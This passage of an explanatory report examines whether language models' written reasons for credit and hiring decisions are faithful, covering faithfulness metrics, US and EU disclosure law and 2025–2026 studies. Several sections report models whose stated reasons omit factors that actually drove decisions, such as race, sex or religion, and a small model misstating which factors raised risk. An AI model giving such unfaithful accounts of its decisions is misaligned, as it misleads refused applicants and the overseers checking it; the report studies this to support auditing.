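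The debt ratio may still have contributed to the refusal, because at least two rules fit all three runs. The model might refuse anyone with less than two years in the job, whatever they owe. Or it might refuse such people only if their debt ratio is also above 36%. Under the first rule, the stated reason is false. Under the second, the debt ratio was a real cause, and the applicant could get the loan today by cutting her monthly payments by $400, to 36% of her income.

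The lender could tell the two rules apart with one more run that sets monthly debts at $1,400, or 35% of income, and leaves the job at eight months. The system would refuse the application under the first rule and approve it under the second. The earlier run at 40% couldn't distinguish them because it didn't lower the debts far enough. A lender that tests only one smaller value may miss the threshold and wrongly conclude that the factor is irrelevant.

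Changing facts one at a time can also miss a cause. Imagine another lender whose model refuses anyone who has either a high debt ratio or a late bill, and an applicant who has both. Correcting only one of them leaves the refusal in place because the other is enough to trigger it, so neither seems to matter, although together they explain the refusal. To catch such cases, the lender has to change facts in combination. A file with ten facts has 45 pairs, and 1,024 combinations if each fact can take just two values, so staff need some idea of which facts to combine. The written reasoning can suggest some to try.

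A language model may not always give the same answer for the same file, so comparing one run of each version could mislead the lender. If the model approves the original file in one run out of 20 and the version with longer employment in 18 out of 20, the lender can be fairly confident that length of employment matters. But the model may be responding to what longer employment suggests about the applicant, since someone with three years in a job is probably a little older and has a steadier income.

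### Why one rationale can pass and fail

Whether the debt ratio is a faithful reason also depends on how the lender interprets it. "Declined: debt-to-income 46%" could mean that the ratio was enough to cause the refusal, or that the lender would have approved the loan without it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the standard measures of faithfulness test different claims of this sort and can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

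Two of the measures apply to a rationale R that picks out certain facts in a file x. Let s be the model's score in favour of refusal. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

The first formula measures how far the score falls when the file keeps only the facts that the rationale names. A low number is good, because the score hardly falls if those facts are enough to support the refusal. The second measures how far the score falls when the file keeps everything except those facts. A high number is good, because the score falls a long way if the refusal depended on them.

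The two measures give different results when factors interact. The invented loan can illustrate this if each missing fact is replaced with a value from a typical approved applicant. The example assumes that the late bill has no effect and that the score is 0.9 when the model refuses and 0.1 when it approves. The rationale mentions only the debt ratio. The last column gives the debt ratio's share of the 0.8 difference in score between the applicant and the approved profile, from a calculation explained below.

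| How the model decides | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Share for debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short job is enough for refusal, and debt is irrelevant | 0.8 (fails) | 0 (fails) | 0 |
| Refusal requires high debt and a short job together | 0.8 (fails) | 0.8 (passes) | 0.4 |
| High debt or a short job is enough for refusal | 0 (passes) | 0 (fails) | 0.4 |

The approval at 36 months of employment rules out the last row for this lender, but another lender's model might work that way. The two measures give different results in the second and last rows, though both are correct. In the second row, the refusal depends on the debt ratio, but the debt ratio can't produce it alone. In the last row, the debt ratio is enough to produce a refusal, but removing it doesn't change the decision because the applicant's time in the job is still too short.

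A third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each factor a numerical weight. It compares the change in score that the weights predict with the change that occurs when a tester alters the file:

$$\text{infidelity} = \text{average of } (\text{predicted change} - \text{actual change})^2$$

The average covers all the alterations that the tester tries, and a low average is good. When refusal requires both factors, fixing the debt, the job, or both lowers the score by 0.8 in each case. No pair of fixed weights fits all three cases, because weights of 0.8 each match the single changes but predict a drop of 1.6 when both are fixed.

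To explain such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures of faithfulness in a common form. All eight judge an explanation against the model's behaviour, but they differ in the claim they attribute to it, the altered files they use to test it, and how they combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the disagreements come neither from rival ideas of what faithfulness is nor from errors in measuring one agreed quantity. More accurate measurement wouldn't resolve them, so the choice of measure has to depend on the purpose of the explanation and the rules that govern it.

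Their case study is a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in adverse-action notices, the letters US creditors send when they refuse credit. The method starts from an approved reference profile and changes its factors one at a time to the applicant's values, recording how much each change shifts the score. It averages each factor's effect over every possible order of changes and selects the factors with the largest averages.

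The last column of the table applies the same averaging to the invented scores. When refusal requires both factors, whichever comes first adds nothing and whichever comes second adds 0.8, so each averages 0.4. When either factor is enough, the first adds 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each again averages 0.4. Because the shares are identical, a letter based on them alone can't show the applicant whether fixing either problem is enough, as in the first case, or she has to fix both, as in the second.

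Shanklin and colleagues study selected facts and numerical weights. Free text adds a difficulty they don't address, because someone has to decide which facts in a paragraph are given as reasons and which are background before a lender can test it. The one-line refusal avoids this difficulty because it contains only one fact. That fact would fail the sufficiency test under either rule that fits the lender's three runs, and would pass the comprehensiveness test under only one of them.

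### Race, sex and religion

Deterring discrimination is the purpose that suffers most when the reasoning leaves out a factor. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview. They gave the models résumés that were identical except for names suggesting a Black or white, male or female candidate, and instructed them not to discriminate. In simple versions of the task, the models treated the groups almost equally. Once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the employer or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates.

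Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had a model review it, and found no mention of race or sex. They also examined 63 résumés for which the signal of race or sex reversed the decision of Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason, and none of the chains of thought acknowledged this. The researchers suggest that models can plausibly justify a hiring decision without working through it, but must write out more of their reasoning to solve a hard problem. Loan decisions probably resemble hiring decisions in this way.

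Removing names from the files wouldn't have solved the problem. Some models also favoured candidates whose otherwise anonymous résumés mentioned an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. A college can signal more than race, but the difference shrank when Karvonen and Marks suppressed the internal patterns they had linked to race in a separate set of examples. This suggests that race accounted for at least part of the difference.

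*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to lending. Its program reads sample applications, proposes attributes that might influence a model, and writes two versions of each application that differ in one attribute. It then counts the pairs in which the model approves only the first version and the pairs in which it approves only the second. The two counts should be similar if the model is merely inconsistent, so a clear imbalance indicates that the attribute affects decisions. The program reports the attribute as an unmentioned influence only if the model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

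On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, five of the seven models approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, usually without citing sex as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured applicants from ethnic minorities by 6 points and those from minority religions by 3.7 points. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured formal writing and proficient English by 3.3 to 4.8 points. An examiner who checked only for bias by race and sex would miss these language preferences, which could disadvantage immigrants.

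One pair of applications from this experiment closely resembles the invented case. The two had identical finances and differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one on the stated ground that its debt-to-income ratio was too serious a concern, and approved the other on the ground that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. A one-line refusal giving the debt ratio would have reported the number correctly, and a test that changed only the financial inputs would not have found the sentence that made the difference.

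These effects are small, and some are uncertain. For about a third of the influences that the program detected across lending, hiring and university admissions, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. Changing one attribute can accidentally change others. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the proposed attributes for this reason, but some flawed pairs may have remained. The researchers use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions and leave a later audit to determine whether a shift is unlawful or unfair. The models date from 2025, so a lender using a newer one can't assume that it has the same preferences, or even preferences in the same direction.

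A model that mentions race isn't necessarily more reliable. Grok 4.1 Fast commented on applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models did, and in loan files it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Only a comparison of paired applications can show whether that disclaimer is true. Training a model to reason didn't clearly help either. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with a related model without that training and found the same number of unmentioned influences on loan decisions.

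A reviewer who saw only one of the two religion letters would probably have accepted it. Reading more of a model's reasoning can even make a reviewer less effective, as it did in the AI Security Institute simulation that Exame described. The reviewer in that simulation was a model, and loan officers may react differently. A lender could test this by giving some reviewers the input-change results before the rationale and others only the rationale, then comparing how many faulty refusals each group catches.

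## What a refused borrower must be told in the United States and the European Union

Under both American and European law, the reasons in a refusal letter must be the real ones. The American rule predates language models by decades, and the European Union's highest court took a similar position in February 2025. The two systems differ mainly in how much a lender has to explain and whether the borrower must ask first.

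### Principal reasons under Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, implemented by Regulation B, gives refused applicants a right to reasons. Under section 1002.9, a creditor must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, its adverse-action notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Stating that she fell short of the creditor's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough.

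The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on it. Under Comment 9(b)(2)-4 in the Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, a creditor that refuses an applicant based on a credit-scoring system may give only reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. A companion comment covers all decisions and requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Together, the comments amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness, at least for the factors that mattered most.

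The commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons, and it advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It must still give the true reason even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car.

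Congress seems to have expected brief reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* reproduces legislative history with examples of only a few words each, such as short residence in the area or already over-extended finances. Regulation B's sample notice has a section for principal reasons, and proper use of the form satisfies the duty, according to a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules. The invented lender could tick the boxes for excessive obligations in relation to income, delinquent credit obligations and length of employment.

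"Declined: debt-to-income 46%" can therefore be a lawful statement of reasons if the debt ratio was the only principal reason, and the lender could even leave out the figure. But if the late bill was also a principal reason, that statement is unlawful, and so is a three-page letter that discusses the applicant's debts and employment without mentioning the bill. A long letter also has a greater risk of including a reason that the lender's scoring system never used. This would happen if the system ignored employment but a language model mentioned the applicant's eight months in her job to make the letter more convincing.

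### Choosing the principal reasons

The commentary accepts several ways to select reasons from a credit score. A lender can compare the points the applicant received for each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest gaps become the reasons. If sⱼ is the applicant's score on factor j and s̄ⱼ is the average in the comparison group, then

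$$\text{gap}_j = \bar{s}_j - s_j$$

Suppose the invented lender uses a conventional scorecard with a pass mark of 100, and the applicant scores 60:

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above pass mark | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 20 | 42 | 22 | 50 | 30 |
| Late payment | 15 | 33 | 18 | 55 | 40 |
| Time in job | 25 | 27 | 2 | 40 | 15 |

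Comparing the applicant with those just above the pass mark ranks the debt ratio first, while comparing her with all applicants ranks the late payment first. Both methods are accepted, so a lender that listed only the top factor would send a different letter depending on which it used. She needs 40 more points to reach the pass mark of 100. Raising her score for the debt ratio to the average of those who barely passed would add 22, and doing the same for the late payment would add 18. Because she needs both increases to pass, a lender would struggle to argue that only one factor was a principal reason. A letter giving both reasons, "Debt-to-income ratio; late payment", would still be short, and it would alert her to the previous tenant's bill.

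Regulation B does not define how large a factor's effect must be for it to count as a principal reason. It also does not require the lender to tell the applicant that she needs to fix both problems, or how much each must improve. She therefore has grounds for a dispute but little help in planning her next application.

A lender can't simply copy its reasons from the credit bureau's paperwork either. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score in the refusal to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. The CFPB commentary treats these disclosures as insufficient for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because the reasons for a low credit score are not necessarily the lender's reasons for refusing the loan. A language model with the credit report in its prompt could easily give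 the reasons for the low score instead of the lender's reasons.

### The two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars, which set out its view of the law for enforcement agencies. The CFPB concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that creditors that use such algorithms still have to give specific reasons. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, a creditor can't excuse itself by arguing that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand".

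In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB warned creditors that they could not rely on the checklist in the sample forms if none of its reasons specifically and accurately described why they had refused the applicant. If a model lowered an applicant's score because of where she shops, for example, the lender could not tick the box for insufficient income just because it was the closest match.

Neither circular is in effect today. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). The agency's *Withdrawn Guidance* list gives the same date. The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" because the CFPB intended to keep reviewing the documents, but it would not enforce or rely on them in the meantime.

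The CFPB gave general reasons for the withdrawal. It wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it saw no strong reason for firms to have relied on non-binding documents. It also said that much of its past guidance went beyond the statutes, but its example concerned fees for account information. It did not specifically find that either circular had misread the rules on adverse-action notices.

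Lenders must therefore still give accurate reasons. The circulars interpreted the regulation and never bound lenders by themselves, and neither section 1002.9 nor its commentary has an exception for models that are hard to understand. The CFPB's later removal of the effects test from Regulation B changed how the regulation treats unequal outcomes between groups but did not change what a notice must contain. A lender that can't identify why its language model refused someone is in much the same legal position as before May 2025.

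A lender is probably less likely to face a federal investigation now. The CFPB announced in the Federal Register that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require and give low priority to pursuing firms that departed from the withdrawn guidance. It also noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice, the banking regulators and the states have overlapping powers. Any of them could still act against a lender that treats the withdrawal as permission to send vague notices.

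### The refused phone contract

The leading European case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began with a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused to sell or extend the contract to a customer, identified only as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she couldn't afford it.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. For such decisions, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her this information. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond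 what it had already told her.

Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this explanation inadequate, and its decision became final. The company gave her nothing more. When she asked Vienna's city authorities to enforce the decision, they refused, saying the company had done enough.

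CK then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's disclosure.

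The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK, including her score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. As the court read the evidence, the company's explanation was plausible but described a different result from the one that led to the refusal. The judges worried that the right to information would be useless if a company could satisfy it with false information, and they referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

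### What the Court required

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the credit profile. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and must let her understand which of her personal data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should be able to understand how the company used that data.

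The Court derived this standard from the purpose of the information, which is to help people exercise their right under Article 22 to express their view of an automated decision and contest it. They can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. A company therefore can't meet its duty by handing over a complex formula, which most people couldn't use, or a detailed description of every step in the process, which would be neither concise nor intelligible. This rules out part of what the Vienna expert wanted as an explanation for CK, although a court may still need such material to check the company's account.

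As an alternative, the Court of Justice suggested that a national court could find an explanation clear enough if it told the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The Court left the Vienna judges to decide whether such an explanation would be enough for CK.

CK had been refused despite a good score, and the Court distinguished two possible failures by Dun & Bradstreet. If the company had not given her the profile it supplied to the phone operator, she could obtain it through her general right to see her personal data. But the company also had to explain why the profile it had used differed from the result it had described to her. Describing the equal-weighting method could not satisfy the law if that was not the method behind the refusal.

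If the invented applicant lived in the EU, she could use the same general right to see personal data to request the data behind her refusal. She could then discover the previous tenant's bill, even if the lender's explanation did not list it as a reason. The Court treated the right to check data for accuracy as separate from the right to an explanation of the logic, so an applicant who suspects an error has reason to ask for both.

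A company can't refuse an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

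The judgment is also firmer than current American guidance on complicated models. The Court held that complexity does not relieve a company of its duty to explain, and this interpretation binds national courts throughout the EU. The CFPB took almost the same position in 2022, but it has since withdrawn the document, and the position can now only be inferred from Regulation B.

### Consumer credit rules from 20 November 2026

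The right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender could argue that it doesn't apply when a loan officer reviews the model's recommendation and makes a real decision. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit makes that argument less useful. EU countries had until 20 November 2025 to adopt national laws implementing the directive, and those laws apply from 20 November 2026.

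Article 18 of the directive covers creditworthiness checks. According to a summary by Global Relay, a compliance company, when a check involves automated processing, consumers can obtain human intervention from the creditor and a meaningful and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and how the processing works. They can also ask the creditor to review the application.

The word "involves" covers much more than "solely". It could cover a scoring model whose result an officer considers alongside other evidence, and probably a language model that reads payslips and drafts a recommendation. Because this is a directive, the details depend on national law, so a borrower in Spain may have to follow a different procedure from one in Austria.

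The directive also makes human intervention by the lender part of the remedy. If the hypothetical applicant contacts the lender and an employee can only read the model's refusal aloud, she hasn't received much human intervention. To explain and review the assessment, the employee needs access to the file and some understanding of how the lender uses the model.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for firms, describes it as a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The deployer, which is the firm that uses the system, must provide the explanation, not the developer. Annex III of the Act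 lists the relevant high-risk uses, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for many borrowers it may add little to the GDPR and the consumer credit rules.

On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 through a law called the AI Omnibus. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The law firm Cobalt includes creditworthiness assessment among the postponed uses.

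A lender has at least two arguments against that reading. First, the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a lender could claim that until those rules apply, there is no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover. Second, the lender could argue that its system was already in use. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, systems in use before the new date will generally face the high-risk obligations only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is uncertain whether that protection extends to Article 86.

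Even if the right already applies, the lender may find it hard to comply. According to the guide by Agent Liability EU, the developer should give the lender, as deployer, the information it needs through the instructions required by Article 13. But the Omnibus postponed Section 2 of Chapter III, which includes Article 13, until December 2027. Until then, a lender might owe the applicant an explanation while the developer has no duty under Article 13 to help. A cautious lender would secure that help by contract, and a refused borrower would do better to rely on the GDPR or the new consumer credit rules.

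### How the duties compare

The rules differ most in what prompts the explanation and how much of the system it has to cover:

| | Regulation B | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer credit directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The creditor | The firm responsible for the automated decision or score | The creditor | The firm that uses the high-risk system |
| To whom | Refused applicants, including businesses | Individuals who ask about a solely automated decision | Consumers who ask, if the credit check involved automated processing | Individuals whom the decision significantly affects |
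| What | Specific principal reasons | Procedure and principles actually applied, and the data used | The assessment and how the automated processing works | The system's role and the decision's main elements |
| How briefly | A few words per reason, rarely more than four reasons | Concise and intelligible, without a bare formula or every step | Meaningful and comprehensible | Clear and meaningful |

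An American applicant is more likely to receive some explanation, because the lender must send her the reasons or tell her that she can request them. A European who knows her rights can get more, including her data and perhaps what change would have reversed the decision. Someone who doesn't ask may learn little about why the lender refused her.

The firm responsible for explaining a refusal can also differ. In the United States, the applicant deals with the creditor. In the European case, the phone operator refused CK, but CK's complaint was against Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment. The Court had held in *SCHUFA* in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another firm relies on it heavily. A company that sells language-model credit assessments to European lenders could therefore owe borrowers an explanation directly.

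### Whether a model's own rationale is enough

Neither US nor EU law forbids a lender from using text that a language model wrote. Under Regulation B, the model's rationale can serve as the statement of reasons if it is specific, accurately reports the factors behind the refusal and omits no principal reason. The lender needs evidence from outside the text that it meets these conditions. For example, a notice copied from Claude Sonnet 4's refusal in Arcuschin and colleagues' religion test would omit the fact that changed the result.

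The commentary distinguishes scoring systems from judgmental ones, where the reasons must relate to facts "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". Regulation B treats any method as judgmental unless it is a statistically sound scoring system, so a language model that reads a file and refuses the applicant probably counts as judgmental, even though no person reviewed anything. A lender can't gain much from this mismatch, because it must give accurate reasons under either type of system.

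When a language model only puts a scorecard's result into words, the lender can select the reasons from the scorecard, tell the model to include only those, and check every letter automatically for additions and omissions. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender that combines methods must take the reasons from the part the applicant failed. If she passes the scorecard but is refused after a language model's assessment, the letter must give the reasons from that assessment. If her score falls between a clear pass and a clear fail and she is refused after a further review, the reasons must come from both parts.

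A notice may also omit a reason when a human makes the final decision. Suppose a drafting tool recommends refusal partly because of the late bill but mentions only the debt ratio in its memo. The officer reads the memo, agrees and signs. She reviewed only the debt ratio, so a notice that gives it might appear to satisfy the comment on judgmental systems. But if the tool's recommendation swayed her, the late bill also contributed to the refusal, and the notice omits it. An officer who has read the credit report herself is better placed to give accurate reasons.

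For a European borrower, the model's rationale will rarely be enough, even if it is faithful. A short rationale such as "Declined: debt-to-income 46%" doesn't tell her which data the lender used or how the process worked. The full chain of thought may run to thousands of words, which would make it much like the step-by-step account the Court rejected, and it may still not describe the procedure that produced the refusal.

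A lender could write something better without much more text. Suppose the invented case takes place in the EU, with the same amounts in euros, and that tests show that the system refuses people with less than two years in their job only if their debt ratio is above 36%. The lender could send this:

> We used your credit report and the income, debts and employment details on your application. Our automated system refused the loan because your debt payments take 46% of your income and you have been in your job for only eight months. It would have approved the same application with monthly debt payments of €1,400.

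The lender should base the last sentence, the counterfactual, on running the application again with the changed figure. A language model can write a convincing counterfactual whether or not it is true, and a borrower who spends a year reducing her debts to €1,400 would have a serious complaint if the lender had never tested that figure. The lender should also have the evidence ready for the authorities. The GDPR lets a data protection authority demand the information it needs from the lender and from any company that processes personal data on the lender's behalf. If the language model's provider is such a company and has kept the hidden chain of thought, the authority may be able to obtain text that the lender never saw.

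The consumer credit directive and Article 86 require information that a rationale for a single case usually lacks. The model can write that the debt ratio was too high, but its input may not show that the lender automatically rejects every application the model recommends refusing, or that an officer reads every tenth file. Only the lender can describe the system's role, and its description has to match what its staff do. If they sign every draft without reading it, the lender would have to tell the borrower that the model made the decision.

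## Experiments with language models that write reasons for credit decisions

To write a refusal letter, a lender can show a language model the application and ask why the scoring system refused it. It can also calculate the reasons from the scoring system and have the model put them into sentences, or train the model to both make the decision and explain it. Researchers tested all three approaches in 2026, but by different standards. Some compared the model's reasons with the calculation behind the score, and others asked readers which explanation they preferred.

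### From a score to reason codes

A scoring model produces a number, so the lender first has to work out how much each fact contributed to it. Feature attribution divides the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline among the inputs. In SHAP, the best-known method, the shares add up exactly:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi_j$$

Here f(x) is the model's output for the applicant, φ₀ is the baseline, φⱼ is the contribution of input j, and m is the number of inputs.

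Suppose the invented lender's scoring model puts the applicant's chance of default at 35%. For a reference applicant with modest debts, no late bills and five years in the job, it gives 10%. The lender replaces the reference applicant's facts with hers and records the estimates:

| Facts taken from the applicant | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Debt ratio | 16% |
| Late bill | 14% |
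| Debt ratio and late bill | 30% |
| Debt ratio, late bill and short job | 35% |

The debt ratio adds 6 percentage points if the lender changes it before the late bill and 16 if it changes it afterwards, an average of 11. The late bill adds 4 points if changed first and 14 if changed second, an average of 9. If the short job adds 5 points in any order, the three shares add up to 25 points, the whole gap between 10% and 35%.

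Reason codes are the standard phrases that a lender prints on a notice. To choose them, the lender can take the inputs that raised the applicant's risk, rank them by how much they raised it and match each to a phrase. A refused applicant's notice might then list excessive obligations, delinquent credit and length of employment, in that order. If a model stores one fact as several inputs, their contributions need to be combined before ranking. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, used scoring models that split home ownership into four columns (mortgage, own, rent and other), and added up the four contributions first.

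### Where attribution misleads

The result depends on the baseline. If the reference applicant also has a late bill, the estimate starts at 14%. The debt ratio then accounts for 16 points, the short job for 5 and the late bill for nothing, because both applicants have one. The scoring model and the refused applicant are the same as before, but the letter no longer mentions the bill, so she loses the chance to notice that it belongs to a previous tenant.

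Geng and colleagues in effect used two baselines. For one scoring model they used SHAP, which compares an applicant with an average. For the other they multiplied each input by its coefficient, which compares the applicant with someone whose inputs are all zero. That is an odd comparison unless the lender has first rescaled the inputs so that zero means "typical".

Correlated inputs cause a different problem, because the importance of one can be attributed to another. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a scoring system on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. A previous default ranked sixteenth of its 17 inputs, although it was one of the strongest predictors in a simple linear model of the same data. They attribute the low ranking to the lender's own loan grade, from A to G, which already reflects past defaults. A letter based on this ranking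 would mention the grade and omit the default. In the invented case, a letter could likewise cite an "internal grade" and omit the late bill.

Correlated inputs can also make a short list repetitive. Geng and colleagues used data that record the top and bottom of each borrower's score range on FICO, a widely used American credit score, as separate inputs. In every example they print, the two are four points apart. For one borrower, both are among the four most important inputs, so a notice built from that list would give the same fact as two of its four reasons.

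Explanation methods can also disagree about the same decision. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple formula to the scoring system's outputs for slightly altered copies of a file. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall but only one of the top three. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. A lender that lists four reasons in its letter could therefore give an applicant different reasons depending on which method its software uses.

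Even the direction of an effect can vary between applicants. In the SHAP results, income moved the risk in one direction for 53% of applicants and in the other for the rest. That may be sensible, since an income comfortable for a small loan can be inadequate for a large one. But whoever writes the letter can't assume that income affected the applicant's risk in the usual direction.

### Asking the language model to work out the reasons

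The February study by Geng and colleagues used 39,239 loans that the online lender LendingClub made between 2007 and 2011. The researchers trained two scoring models to predict default from 24 inputs. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and the other was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They then gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the details of 500 borrowers with the predicted chance of default, and asked for the four inputs that had contributed most. The score is the fraction of those four that also appear in the reference list:

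$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{inputs on both lists}}{4}$$

In half of the tests, the prompt also included two other borrowers with their correct lists.

| Scoring model | Examples in prompt | GPT-4-turbo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression | Two | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost | None | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
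| XGBoost | Two | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Choosing four inputs out of 24 at random would give an average of about 0.17. Without examples, Claude and Gemini scored lower than that on the logistic regression, which suggests that they were applying general ideas about credit that differed from the scoring model's weights, rather than guessing at random. None of the three named all four inputs correctly for any borrower until it had seen examples.

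The language models couldn't see the scoring model, so these results don't show that they are bad at explaining. An experienced loan officer with the same page of facts would also have had to guess. The reference lists have the weaknesses described above, and two of the three language models date from 2025, while GPT-4-turbo is older. The loans are also old, and LendingClub had made all of them, so the study concerns reasons for a predicted default rather than an actual refusal. But a refused applicant has a right to know what mattered in her case, and without the scoring model's weights in the prompt, even a newer language model can only write what usually matters in lending.

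### Supplying the reasons and asking for sentences

Agreement was almost perfect when Geng and colleagues put the reference ranking in the prompt. In 3,000 outputs, they found one error, in which Claude changed delinquencies in the past two years to the past two months. But they had instructed the models to copy the list in the same order and not to explain anything. The result shows that the models can copy a list, which is necessary for writing an accurate letter but much easier than writing one.

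In August, Pratama and Tseng turned to the letter itself. Their software averaged the SHAP and LIME results and passed the four largest factors, and the direction of each one's effect, to phi-2, a small language model that Microsoft released in 2023. They checked what the model wrote about one applicant, a 34-year-old tenant who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The scoring system estimated a 94% chance of default.

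The size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but phi-2's explanation omitted it. The explanation cited the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and plans for a venture as raising the estimate. Only home ownership status had raised it, because the applicant rented; the other three had lowered it. Age was not among the four factors that phi-2 had received.

An applicant who believed this text might look for a better-paid job instead of asking for a smaller loan, which would have been more useful. The mention of age could also lead to a discrimination complaint against the lender, even though age had slightly helped the applicant.

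This is one failure by a model that no lender would choose today, and Pratama and Tseng say clearly that it can't establish a failure rate. They also draw the broader conclusion that careful prompting isn't enough to keep a letter accurate, but their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The prompt in their appendix includes the applicant's full profile and instructions to compare the case with typical patterns and recommend an action, but no instruction to use only the four factors. A stricter prompt might have prevented some of the errors, and a current model might have made none of them.

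Their remedy is worth having anyway, because it costs almost nothing. Before the lender sends a letter, its software checks that

- every factor in the letter is on the list that the model received;
- the letter gives each factor the right direction;
- the letter mentions the largest factor.

If the letter fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead. The phi-2 text would have failed all three checks. But the checks compare the letter only with the attribution, so a letter that omits a previous default would pass if the attribution had assigned the default's effect to the loan grade.

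### Training one model to decide and explain

*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, January 2026) describes LEXMA, a version of the small open model Qwen3-4B that decides mortgage applications without a separate scoring model. It reasons about an application, writes an explanation and then approves or refuses. The study used public records of American mortgage applications from 2024, with race, ethnicity and sex removed. Lenders had approved about 75% of the applications.

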